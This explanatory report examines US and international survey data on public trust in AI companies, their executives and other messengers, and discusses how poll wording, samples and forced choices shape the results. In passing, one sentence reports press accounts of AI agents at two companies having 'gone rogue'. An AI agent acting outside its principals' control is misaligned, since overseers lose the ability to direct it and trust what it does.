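# Public trust in AI companies, their leaders and other messengers, and its effect on support for AI safety measures

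## What trust, credibility and a messenger effect are

Public trust in AI companies is the public's willingness to rely on firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to develop artificial intelligence safely. Researchers measure it mostly through opinion surveys, and more of those surveys cover the United States than any other country. Pollsters also ask about the firms' executives and about the scientists, journalists and politicians who talk about AI in public. Legislators have a practical interest in the answers because they are deciding how tightly to regulate AI, and some of the people who warn about its dangers also sell it.

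People may distrust AI companies, want strict rules as a result, and take a warning more seriously from somebody outside the industry. These are separate claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false. Telling them apart takes a few definitions and some care about what a survey can show.

### Trust and its parts

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party because they expect it to do something important to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. The last condition matters most for AI because few people outside a company can see how it tests a model before release. Most have to decide whether to trust the company without being able to check.

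Three judgements about the trusted party contribute to this willingness. Ability is skill in a particular field. Goodwill, which the paper calls benevolence, is a wish to do right by the person trusting, apart from any profit in it. Honesty here refers to what Mayer and colleagues call integrity, which is a little broader than telling the truth. It means keeping to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. A firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would be predictable, but it would have integrity in this sense only if the person judging it approved of that principle.

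Mayer and colleagues held that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, and that too little of any one can undermine trust. Someone may think an AI company's engineers are the best in the world and still expect its managers to release a model too early because a rival is about to. Greater ability would not address that concern. A single survey question about whether people "trust" a company combines doubts about its competence with doubts about its motives, though a better product would address only the first.

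People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, and this disposition matters most when they know little about the party they are judging. Survey respondents who have never thought much about who runs an AI company are roughly in that position. The model describes trust between two specific parties in a workplace, so applying it to the public's trust in an industry goes somewhat beyond its original scope.

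Liking someone is different from trusting them. A person can enjoy a billionaire's jokes without wanting him to look after her savings. Credibility is narrower than trust or liking. It is how expert and honest a speaker seems on a particular subject, so a nurse may be credible about AI in hospitals but not about the export of computer chips. The idea goes back to studies that Hovland, Janis and Kelley published in 1953. As Mayer and colleagues recount, they split credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, and judged trustworthiness by whether the speaker had a motive to lie.

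People can use a product without trusting its maker. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), sponsored by a technology-industry association, 48% of registered voters used AI tools at least a couple of times a month. The same week, in Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), an advocacy group's survey of 2,257 likely voters, 12% trusted the companies developing AI to give safety adequate priority and 70% distrusted them to do so. If both samples represented the same population, at least 18% of voters would be using AI tools while distrusting the companies, because 48% and 70% add up to 118%. If use and distrust were unrelated, the share would be about a third. Mayer and colleagues explain that people cooperate without trust when little is at stake (as when asking a chatbot for a recipe), when somebody else will punish misconduct, when the other side's interests happen to match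 their own, or when they have no alternative.

A messenger is the person or organization that an audience believes a message comes from. Insiders are people who build AI, research it or lead an AI company. A university researcher and a chief executive may know the same amount about AI but have very different financial stakes in it. Generalist communicators explain AI to a broad audience but are not AI researchers and don't work in the industry. They can be journalists, video makers, clergy or politicians.

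### What counts as a safety measure

Safety measures are rules meant to limit harm from AI. They range from a duty to report serious incidents to required testing, a slowdown in development or a ban. Demand Progress asked people to choose between minimum national safety standards that developers must meet before releasing a model and letting developers decide for themselves what is safe enough. The standards were chosen by 86%, and 7% chose to leave the decision to developers. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that majorities supported government regulation, testing by independent experts and companies collaborating on shared rules. These results don't show whether people would support a slowdown or a ban, which would require them to give something up.

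Some AI questions that pollsters often ask are not about safety measures. In 2025, for example, Congress repeatedly considered barring states from passing their own AI laws, and pollsters asked about it each time. That dispute is over who may regulate AI, so a voter who wants strict federal rules could reasonably take either side.

### Polls, correlations and experiments

Suppose a newspaper prints a short warning that advanced AI could cause a disaster and that the government should require safety tests before any release. One version quotes the chief executive of an AI company, and the other quotes a schoolteacher. Readers may respond differently depending on who gives the warning.

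If a pollster asked a thousand people whom they would believe about the risks of AI, 60% might name a teacher and 20% an executive. Those results would describe the two messengers' reputations, but not how people respond to an actual warning from either one. People who say they would believe a teacher may be unmoved when a teacher warns them, and people who distrust executives may still take an executive's warning seriously because the claim is alarming whoever makes it.

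The pollster could also check whether people who distrust executives are more likely to favour required tests. Suppose 80% of the distrustful favour them, against 60% of everyone else. This 20-point gap is a correlation between attitudes, and it could arise even if distrust had no effect on support. People who already wanted tests may have come to distrust executives for resisting them, or a general unease about technology may lead people both to distrust executives and to favour tests. Researchers can compare people of similar age, party and level of worry, but this accounts only for the factors they measured. Even if distrust did raise support for tests, the pollster would still not know how support would change if a teacher delivered the warning instead of an executive.

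Finding that out means changing the speaker and nothing else. In a survey experiment, researchers assign each respondent at random to one version of a text, and everybody then answers the same question. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* sets out the logic for experiments on wording, and it holds equally for speakers: random assignment makes the two groups essentially identical, so a significant difference in their answers comes from the difference between the versions. The messenger effect is that difference:

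messenger effect = (average response to message M from speaker A) − (average response to message M from speaker B)

Suppose a thousand people read each version and rate their support for required tests from 1 to 7. The average is 5.2 after the teacher's warning and 5.0 after the executive's. With the teacher as speaker A, the messenger effect is +0.2 points. To compare it with results on other scales, researchers divide by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. If the SD is 1.5, the effect is about 0.13 SD. With groups this large, chance alone would produce differences of up to about 0.13 points in 19 out of 20 repetitions, so an effect of 0.2 points is probably real, while an effect of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

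The difference between the two averages does not show whether either warning changed anyone's support. To measure that, the researchers need another group that reads no warning. If that group averaged 5.3, both speakers would have lowered support, the teacher by less. An average can also hide Democrats and Republicans moving in opposite directions. And because a teacher differs from a chief executive in wealth, expertise, likeability and financial stake, this experiment could not show which difference mattered.

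Some randomised studies of AI opinion don't measure a messenger effect. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans material that presented AI's environmental impact as either positive or negative. The positive version made people more optimistic about that impact and less inclined to support regulation, which is an effect of the message rather than the messenger. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows respondents two proposed AI regulations and asks them to pick one and rate both. The proposals vary in whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rule, whether its purpose would be safety or innovation, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. This design can show whom people want to write the rules, but not whose warnings change their minds.

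Ordinary polls sometimes show differences that look like a messenger effect but may have other causes. Demand Progress found that 57% of Democrats favoured letting states make their own AI laws. It then told Democrats that the bill to stop states from doing so came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans, and 71% wanted their party's leaders to oppose it. Trump's name may well account for some of the 14-point difference, but the poll can't show how much. The second question asked what party leaders should do, rather than what states should be free to do, and no randomly chosen group answered it without hearing Trump's name.

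### Reading a poll

Small changes in the wording of a poll question can produce large changes in the result. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Support was 43% when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Polling on the dispute over state AI laws offers an example closer to this report's subject. TechNet, Demand Progress and the Institute for Family Studies, a family-policy think tank that worked with the survey firm YouGov, all polled on the issue in November 2025.

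| Sponsor | What respondents were choosing between | Result | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | One national AI policy, or 50 states mandating their own | 71% national, 29% states | None recorded |
| Demand Progress | Allowing states to make their own AI laws, or not | 52% allow, 35% not | 12% |
| Institute for Family Studies | Supporting or opposing a provision in a military spending bill to block states from regulating AI | 57% oppose, 19% support | 24% |

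These results do not necessarily contradict each other, because the polls asked different questions. TechNet did not offer the option of Congress setting a minimum that states may add to. When Demand Progress offered that option, 53% chose it, and 34% chose a single national standard that states could not exceed. The Institute for Family Studies asked about blocking state laws and using a military bill to do so in a single question, so respondents could have objected to either.

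The order of questions also matters. TechNet asked about support for one national policy twice, with a dozen other questions in between. Most of those gave reasons for a national standard: competition with China, the burden on start-ups and gaps in security. Support rose from 71% to 75%, and TechNet put the second figure at the top of its findings.

People tend to agree with statements worded to invite agreement. In *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, 81% of voters agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", while 59% opposed the actual provision, a ten-year block on state AI regulation. Loaded phrasing probably explains part of the gap, and the format may explain some too, because some respondents agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. *Acquiescence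 Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* shows that this habit can distort correlations between beliefs as well as estimates of how common they are. If a survey on trust asks people to agree or disagree that AI companies are untrustworthy, and then that government should slow AI down, the habitual agreers will say yes to both and make the two opinions look more closely connected than they are.

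Poll totals depend on whether "don't know" answers are counted. In the Institute for Family Studies' poll, opposition rises from 57% to 75% if the 24% who were unsure are left out. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), reporting a summer survey of 1,320 American adults, avoids this by counting "don't know", "not sure" and refusals in every percentage. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found that only 11% of the questions in a database of AI surveys offered a "don't know" option. Some people will answer even when they know nothing about the subject. The review cites an Ipsos poll in which 12% claimed to know at least a fair amount about a politician whom Ipsos had made up.

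Poll results also depend on who answers. Many online polls use opt-in panels of volunteers. A probability-based panel, such as the one behind Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), selects people at random, so that everyone in the population has a known chance of inclusion. A review by Dreksler and colleagues found that 18% of the AI studies for which they had the information used probability samples, while 43% used online samples with no quotas or adjustments. Weighting can match a volunteer panel to the population on age, education or past vote, but it does little about people who answer carelessly. The review cites Pew research that found 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources gave bogus answers. These answers lean positive, so they do not cancel out. The usual margin of error covers none of these problems, because it reflects only the chance variation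 in random sampling.

Advocacy groups, like companies, can have an interest in the results of the polls they sponsor. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, which reports 81% support for AI guardrails in closely contested House districts, comes from a group that campaigns for such laws. Dreksler and colleagues warn that organisations may publish only the results that suit them, and they advise checking the summary against the full questions and percentages. In the fight over state AI laws, both sides have published summaries that fail this check. TechNet announced that 68% of voters thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but those voters had agreed with a statement about "national security standards". The Institute for Family Studies claimed majorities against the disputed provision "across parties", but only 43% of Trump voters opposed it and 32% were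 unsure.

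## How far the public trusts AI companies

Most Americans doubt that businesses will use AI responsibly, and slightly more doubted it in 2026 than a year earlier. Yet several of the firms that build AI, or the chips it runs on, have some of the better reputations in American business. The level of distrust depends on whether pollsters ask about companies in general or a particular company, and on what people are trusting the company to do.

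### From 2018 to 2026

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out. Each person rated their confidence in five organisations, drawn at random from a list of 15, "to develop AI in the best interests of the public", so roughly 670 people rated each one. For tech companies, 44% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence, close to the figures for university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%). When asked a similar question about managing AI rather than developing it, 41% had that much confidence in tech companies and 26% in the federal government. Facebook came last by a wide margin. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data, was recent, but Facebook had also done badly in a pilot survey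 a year earlier.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Zhang and Dafoe found that people's trust in companies did not predict whether they supported developing AI. By contrast, earlier research on genetically modified food had found that people who distrusted the industry were more likely to oppose the product.

Later pollsters asked different questions, so their results can't be used to measure a decline from the 44% directly. The industry has also changed since 2018, when OpenAI was listed as an example of a non-profit research organisation. The following year it announced a restructuring to attract investors.

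The best recent trend data come from Gallup and Bentley University, which have asked Americans since 2023, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" In 2023, 21% answered "a lot" or "some". The figure reached 31% in May 2025, when Gallup (2025) surveyed 3,007 adults from its randomly recruited panel. Only 3% chose "a lot" and 28% "some", while 41% did not trust businesses much and 28% did not trust them at all. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "a lot" or "some" has since fallen to 27%.

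Opinion shifted much more among young adults. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share with at least some trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. A ten-point fall would rarely happen by chance, even if only 300 people of that age had answered each year. The share of this age group who think AI does more harm than good also rose, from 36% to 47%, so their loss of trust in businesses may be part of a wider turn against the technology.

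Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, including a bank with a chatbot or a supermarket that uses AI to forecast demand. Demand Progress asked likely voters specifically about the companies developing AI, and only 12% trusted those companies to give safety adequate priority.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, asked whether AI development was "being led by people or organizations that represent your interests". Only 5% said yes, while 47% said no and 46% said they did not know enough to say. People who said they knew a great deal about AI were much more likely to give an answer, with 64% saying no and 9% saying yes. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, 29% said no and 69% could not say. Learning about AI may make people more suspicious of the companies, but people who already dislike the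 companies may also read more about them.

### The industry and its brands

Morning Consult, a polling company, got a negative result from one trust question and a positive result from another. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a survey of 1,048 US adults on 6 May 2026 that asked whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies scored −14, meaning the share who distrusted them was 14 points larger than the share who trusted them. Large tech companies scored −18, news organisations −22 and the federal government −28. Only the respondents themselves, their families and their friends scored above zero. As in 2018, companies did better than the federal government.

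Morning Consult continuously surveys people on whether they trust named brands "to do the right thing". Average net trust across ten leading AI brands was +8.5 in April 2026, down from a peak near +12 in October 2025.

These questions also differ in ways other than naming the brand. Doing the right thing is a looser standard than using AI responsibly, and the ten brands include Microsoft Copilot and Apple Intelligence, whose makers were well known long before they sold AI. The positive score is also weak compared with those of other consumer brands, most of which attract little distrust. Of the 198 product categories Morning Consult tracks, AI has the tenth-highest distrust among people who have heard of the brands, at 25.5%, compared with 25.4% for social media and 32.2% for tobacco.

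Most people have no opinion on whether to trust a given AI brand. In March and April 2026, an average of 25% trusted a brand, 17% distrusted it and 58% did not know or had no opinion. For Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, 73% had no opinion. Many people have not heard of some AI companies. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a survey of 2,187 registered voters in March 2026. At least 92% had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, but only 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Few respondents were ticking names at random, since only 1.8% claimed to know a company that the researchers had invented.

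People who have heard of neither Anthropic nor xAI can still say they distrust "AI companies". Their answer probably reflects feelings about AI itself, or about big technology firms, as much as anything an AI developer has done. But naming a firm does not always raise trust. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that people had less confidence in each big tech company to manage AI than in "tech companies" as a group.

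Net trust in the different brands is also diverging. Over the year to April 2026, it rose 6 points for Google's Gemini and 1.4 for Anthropic, but fell 2.2 for OpenAI and 5.5 for xAI. It fell for seven of the ten brands, even as the share of Americans using chatbots kept rising, from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026.

### The reasons people give

For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 US adults answering questions aloud, without fixed answer options, between 23 March and 3 April, then transcribed and sorted the replies. One question named six companies and asked, "Do you have strong feelings, positive or negative, about any of these companies?" Most respondents had little to say because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart.

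Those who did have views talked about ethical conduct, privacy and surveillance, and whether a company put profit before the public good. xAI and the data-analysis company Palantir drew the most criticism. Several people praised Anthropic for its position on military and surveillance uses. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, these are judgements of goodwill and integrity rather than ability.

Slingshot Strategies then told respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had blacklisted the company and signed a deal with OpenAI. The next question was about AI in war, but many people in both parties used their answers to praise Anthropic. A 27-year-old Democrat in Ohio said that "OpenAI are traitors to humanity and Anthropic should get a medal." These answers show how people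 react when told the story, not how many already knew it. Some people miss news about AI companies. When the firm asked about xAI's chatbot, Grok, producing sexualised images of women and children, 13% said they had never heard of it.

Morning Consult's May survey asked people which statements about US AI companies they agreed with. While 24% agreed that the companies were innovative and their technology impressive, 13% agreed that they were sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products might do, and the same share agreed that they were upfront about limitations and risks. A third thought the companies dismissed or played down legitimate concerns. The most common complaints were that their products had spread misinformation (39%) and threatened jobs (38%). Only 20% saw a real risk that the products would end human civilisation. Much of the distrust therefore has little to do with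 the catastrophes that worry many AI safety researchers.

### Republicans and Democrats

The widest party gap for a single AI developer appears in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations by The Harris Poll and the news outlet Axios (The Harris Poll, 2026). In December 2025, the poll asked 6,226 Americans to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. In February and March 2026, a new sample of 18,523 people rated the 100 companies named most often, each person rating only companies they were at least somewhat familiar with. About 325 people rated each company, and a formula combined their ratings into one score.

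Harris says each person rated two companies on six dimensions, while Axios (2026) says three companies and seven dimensions. Two companies per person fits the sample better, since it gives about 370 ratings per company and three would give about 560. destinationCRM's *The Harris Poll Launches QuestRQ for Reputation Intelligence* reports that Harris names the six dimensions for a related product as trust, vision, quality, relevance, ethics and culture. Trust is only one of these, so a company can make up for a low trust rating with good products or a clear plan.

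OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). About 325 people rated OpenAI, perhaps a hundred from each party. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points (an assumption), chance alone would produce a gap of no more than about 5.5 points 95% of the time, well below the 12 points seen in 2026.

The poll's method changed over the period compared, as it had nine dimensions in 2024, according to Axios (2024). Harris found that its 2026 revision moved company scores by only 0.1 points on average, but the effect could be larger for one company or one party. The gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok.

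Harris attributes the shift to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power, and to the Trump administration's embrace of AI. Both explanations are plausible, but the poll tested neither. Anthropic, which has clashed with the administration, has a gap of only 1 point and ranks 15th overall, while OpenAI ranks 68th. Anthropic first entered the ranking in 2026, so there is no earlier gap to compare (The Washington Times, 2026). Its high rank reflects only the opinions of people who know the company.

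Morning Consult's tracking also shows a widening gap between the parties. Democrats' average net trust in the ten AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Gallup, however, found that Republicans' trust in businesses fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group, though they remained the most trusting. Republicans may trust the AI brands as much as before but have less trust in the businesses that use them.

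Republicans trust AI companies more than Democrats do mostly because fewer of them are hostile to the companies. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 5% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats thought that the people leading AI development represented their interests. Fewer Republicans than Democrats said the opposite (35% compared with 54%), because more Republicans said they did not know enough.

### Technology companies that people admire

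Some of the biggest AI companies have good reputations, which needs explaining if the public distrusts AI companies. *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (The Harris Poll, 2026) placed Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fourth, behind a pet-supply retailer, Toyota and Samsung. Alphabet, which owns Google and is as much an AI developer as OpenAI, earned a "very good" score, as did Apple, Amazon and Microsoft (Giles, 2026, *Which companies have the best and worst reputations, according to Americans?*).

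These companies earned much of their reputation from search engines, phones and next-day delivery. Nvidia came first in an overall ranking in 2024 but eighth for trust, according to Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024). When Morning Consult asked specifically about using AI responsibly, large tech companies scored −18, slightly worse than AI companies. Admiration for some brands shows that Americans don't dislike every company that builds AI, but they may still distrust such companies to act responsibly.

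Meta, which owns Facebook, gets little of this goodwill. It scored 59.6 in the 2024 ranking, compared with 71.8 for OpenAI and 77.6 for Alphabet, and Giles lists it with X and TikTok among the companies that people viewed less favourably in 2026. Facebook was already last in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey. A company's record in an older business seems to raise or lower public trust in its work on AI.

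### Countries where trust is rising

The claim that the public distrusts AI companies is harder to support outside the United States. Morning Consult tracks trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries, and in all of them more people trust it than distrust it. Only six have lower net trust than the United States. The table gives net trust in April 2026 and the change since April 2025, with Google's Gemini for comparison.

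| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT | Change for ChatGPT | Change for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 72.5 | +9.9 | +22.3 |
| Brazil | 55.5 | +8.2 | +29.3 |
| South Korea | 47.1 | +4.9 | +26.2 |
| Germany | 21.8 | +4.5 | +9.6 |
| United States | 18.0 | −1.4 | +6.0 |
| United Kingdom | 11.2 | +4.6 | +4.6 |
| Sweden | 10.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 |
| Australia | 6.7 | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| Canada | 3.0 | −3.1 | +0.5 |

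Trust averages 9.7 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, about 30 points below the other countries. But Sweden and the Netherlands (10.0) are no more trusting than Britain, and trust in ChatGPT rose in Britain over the year. Both findings count against Laughlin's description of distrust as almost entirely a problem of the English-speaking developed world. English-speaking countries differ more from the others in how trust is changing. ChatGPT lost trust in three of them and in none of the other countries for which Morning Consult gives a trend.

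People may trust ChatGPT more than its maker, OpenAI. In the United States, net trust is 18 for ChatGPT and about 9 for OpenAI. If the same is true elsewhere, the table overstates how much people in India or Brazil trust the company. Surveys of this kind also tend to miss people who are not online, who are a larger share of the population in poorer countries.

In most of the countries surveyed, people aged 65 and over trust ChatGPT much less than the young do, but in the United States the gap is small. Net trust in Britain is 14.8 among adults under 30 and −6.5 among those 65 and over. In the United States, it is 12.9 among adults under 30 and 10.3 among those 65 and over, with a peak of 26.3 among people aged 30 to 44.

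The other international evidence is less favourable to the companies. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in technology companies fell by 3 percentage points worldwide going into 2026, based on an annual survey of trust in institutions by Edelman, a public-relations firm. China was among the few countries where trust rose. Edelman asked about a whole sector and Morning Consult about two popular products, so both results could be right. People may come to rely on a chatbot while growing warier of the industry that sells it.

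## What people think of AI executives and tech billionaires

AI executives tend to be less popular than the companies they run. In May 2026 the polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters about eight technology companies and eight executives. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had an average net favourability (the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative one) of about +20, while Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI scored between −20 and −42. All eight executives scored below zero, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft (−3), Dario Amodei of Anthropic (−33), Sam Altman of OpenAI (−51) and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (−66). No company scored below −42, so Altman and Zuckerberg were both less popular than their own companies.

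These results come from *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release by Veleonis, a consultancy that advises clients on technology, politics and public opinion. Such a firm stands to gain if AI companies think they have a reputation problem.

The voters co/efficient reached, by text message and landline, also seem more wary of AI than Americans in general. 68% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Lahiri, 2026). And 60% used AI tools rarely or never, while 43% in a spring survey by YouGov (2026) used them less than once a month or not at all. Anthropic's low score in the co/efficient poll fits this pattern, since people with an opinion of the company in Morning Consult's tracking trusted it by about two to one. The executives'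 true scores are therefore probably less bad than these, though the order of the four men should be more reliable than the scores themselves.

### Nine leaders, as young adults see them

Young adults rank the same men differently. In a survey published in August 2026, the business news channel CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology leaders they trusted to act responsibly on AI. A majority distrusted each of them.

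Press accounts of the results mostly differ by a point or so. Financial Express puts distrust of Amodei at about 76% and of Google's Sundar Pichai at 74%, while TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* puts both at 75%. Gizmodo also gives about 75% for Altman, but this is probably a mistake, since *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives 69% and TechSpot reports that 31% trusted him. The table uses the most exact figure for each person. It also includes the co/efficient scores and, from Financial Express, Forbes' estimates of each man's wealth.

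| Leader | Trust (ages 18–34) | Distrust (ages 18–34) | Net favourability (voters) | Wealth, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 35% | 65% | −3 | 1.3 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 31% | 69% | −51 | 3.3 |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | 30% | 70% | – | 889.9 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 29% | 71% | −66 | 198.8 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | under 30% | just over 70% | – | 193.5 |
| Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | 26% | 74% | – | 1.3 |
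| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 24% | 76% | −33 | 15.5 |
| Peter Thiel, Palantir | 21% | 79% | – | 31.9 |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | 19% | 81% | – | 15.9 |

### Why Amodei and Altman change places

Amodei's net score was 18 points better than Altman's among voters but 14 points worse among young adults, whose net trust (trust minus distrust) was −52 for Amodei and −38 for Altman. Chance would rarely produce a 14-point gap in a random sample of this size.

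Age is the most visible difference between the two surveys, and it does affect trust in the industry. Laughlin puts average net trust in AI brands at 4.1 among Generation Z, roughly people in their teens and twenties, and at 17.7 among millennials, the next generation up. But a general lack of trust among young people would lower the ratings of both Altman and Amodei, and Altman and Zuckerberg scored better with young adults than with voters. For age to reverse the order of Altman and Amodei, young people would need a specific reason to favor Altman or dislike Amodei that older people don't share. They may have one, but only a survey that asked every age group the same question could show it.

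People were also answering different questions, one about whom they liked and the other about whom they trusted. In the co/efficient survey, voters liked Google, but only 10% picked it as the company they most trusted to develop AI responsibly, and 59% picked none of the eight companies or were unsure. This could help explain why Nadella did so much worse on trust than on favourability. It explains less of the change between Amodei and Altman. When Morning Consult asks about trust and lets people say they have no opinion, Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly tied, with net scores of about +8 and +9. Among people with an opinion, 65% trust Anthropic and 58% trust OpenAI.

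Events between May and August could also explain this, though by August both companies had been in the news because their AI agents had "gone rogue", as TechSpot put it, so any damage to reputation should have affected both men.

The most likely explanation is that CNBC's respondents had to choose between trust and distrust, and many did not know who Amodei was. For each of the eight leaders with exact figures, trust and distrust add up to 100%, so no one was counted as "don't know". In Morning Consult's tracking, 44% of adults had no opinion on OpenAI and 73% had none on Anthropic, and Amodei is probably less well known than his company.

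To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 30% of respondents know who Amodei is and 45% of those trust him, while 70% know who Altman is and 38% of those trust him. Suppose also that 15% of respondents choose "trust" when they have to judge a man they have never heard of.

Amodei: 0.30 × 45% + 0.70 × 15% = 24%

Altman: 0.70 × 38% + 0.30 × 15% ≈ 31%

These percentages match CNBC's, even though in the example the people who know each man trust Amodei more. Net favourability, by contrast, usually counts people without a view for neither side, which keeps a little-known person's score close to zero. Amodei's −33 may therefore mean only that fewer voters have heard of him than of Altman, not that those who have heard of him like him better.

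This explanation has two weaknesses. The example does not apply if CNBC offered a "don't know" option and left those answers out of its percentages, because then nobody had to guess. Obscurity also does not explain the other results, since Nadella came first and is presumably less famous than Musk or Zuckerberg. Nadella may have benefited from Microsoft's reputation if respondents saw each leader's company beside his name, but then Pichai, who came sixth, should have benefited from Google's.

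A forced choice also makes distrust look more settled than it is. In Morning Consult's May survey, which let people tick any number of statements about AI companies, 12% agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people ran them. At least 60% therefore ticked neither. Tick-lists, however, understate distrust, because people skip statements they would agree with if asked directly. The share of Americans who definitely distrust AI executives probably lies between 28% and the 65% to 81% in CNBC's results.

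Pollsters can avoid the problem of unfamiliar names by asking about executives as a group. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) does this with a question about "the leaders of major AI companies". Respondents can answer without having heard of Amodei, but one may be thinking of Musk and another of nobody in particular.

### Wealth, past conduct and jobs

One theory is that people object to AI because they resent being told that their lives will change while a few men, some worth more than $100 billion, make the big decisions. Talking Points Memo's commentary *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* discusses how much of the opposition comes from this "anti-oligarchic sentiment".

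The CNBC results are weak evidence against the theory that wealth itself breeds distrust. Across the nine executives, the rank correlation between wealth and distrust is about 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two orders match exactly. Musk, for example, has more than 600 times Pichai's fortune but did slightly better. The evidence is weak because most people have little idea whether an executive is worth one billion dollars or fifteen. All nine are also billionaires, so comparing them can't show whether people would trust an executive more if he were not one.

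What a company does seems to matter more. Karp and Thiel, the two least trusted men, both lead Palantir, which, according to TechSpot, has helped US immigration authorities find people to deport and supplied military targeting systems to the Pentagon. The company also drew heavy criticism in Slingshot Strategies' survey. Respondents who objected to deportations or to the war in Gaza may have been judging the two men more on those grounds than on AI.

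Social media may have damaged the reputation of the whole industry. TechCrunch editor Russell Brandom argues that people's experience of it is a big reason they resist technology companies' plans for AI. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) quotes him citing a survey in which 64% of Americans thought social media had harmed democracy. Zuckerberg's score of −66 among voters supports his argument. Young adults' answers support it less, because they trusted Zuckerberg and Musk, who both own social networks, slightly more than Amodei, whose company has never run one. A bad record in social media probably makes people trust an executive less, but they can also distrust executives who have no such record.

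Fear of job losses is common enough to be a cause of distrust in AI executives. In YouGov's spring survey, 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country and 7% expected it to increase them. In the CNBC survey of young people, 45% thought AI would harm their careers and 10% thought it would help. TechRadar attributes young people's distrust of the executives to this fear, but its article does not compare distrust among those who feared for their careers with distrust among everyone else. General pessimism could explain both the fear and the distrust, since nearly 80% of the same young people took a negative view of the US economy.

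Some of the fear also exceeds the job losses AI has caused so far. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), also conducted with Generation Lab, 27% of 18- to 34-year-olds believed that an employer had replaced them or someone they knew with AI. Axios notes that research suggests the true share of job losses from AI is smaller. People can still blame AI executives for losses they wrongly attribute to AI.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* includes a March 2026 survey of 2,716 people, who trusted leaders' reassurances about AI less when they concerned jobs. The firm tests how far political videos raise support for Democrats. Respondents rated their trust in two statements from "leaders in government and the technology industry". When the leaders said that AI would create economic productivity benefiting everyone, 36% trusted the statement and 56% distrusted it.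 When they said that AI would not cause widespread job losses, 26% trusted it and 67% distrusted it. The speakers were the same in both questions, so the 21-point difference in net trust must come from the claims. Part of the disbelief is therefore about jobs, and people would probably also doubt the same reassurance from other speakers. The questions grouped politicians with executives, so the results don't show which of them people doubted.

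### Billionaires in general and AI in particular

Much of this hostility does not depend on AI. In December 2025 Blue Rose Research asked 6,265 people to choose between two descriptions of the country. Most (64%) chose "things in America are rigged for the elite", with big corporations and the wealthy playing by their own rules, while 26% chose the view that things are mostly fair for people who work hard. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 88% thought the system was rigged, compared with 41% of Trump voters.

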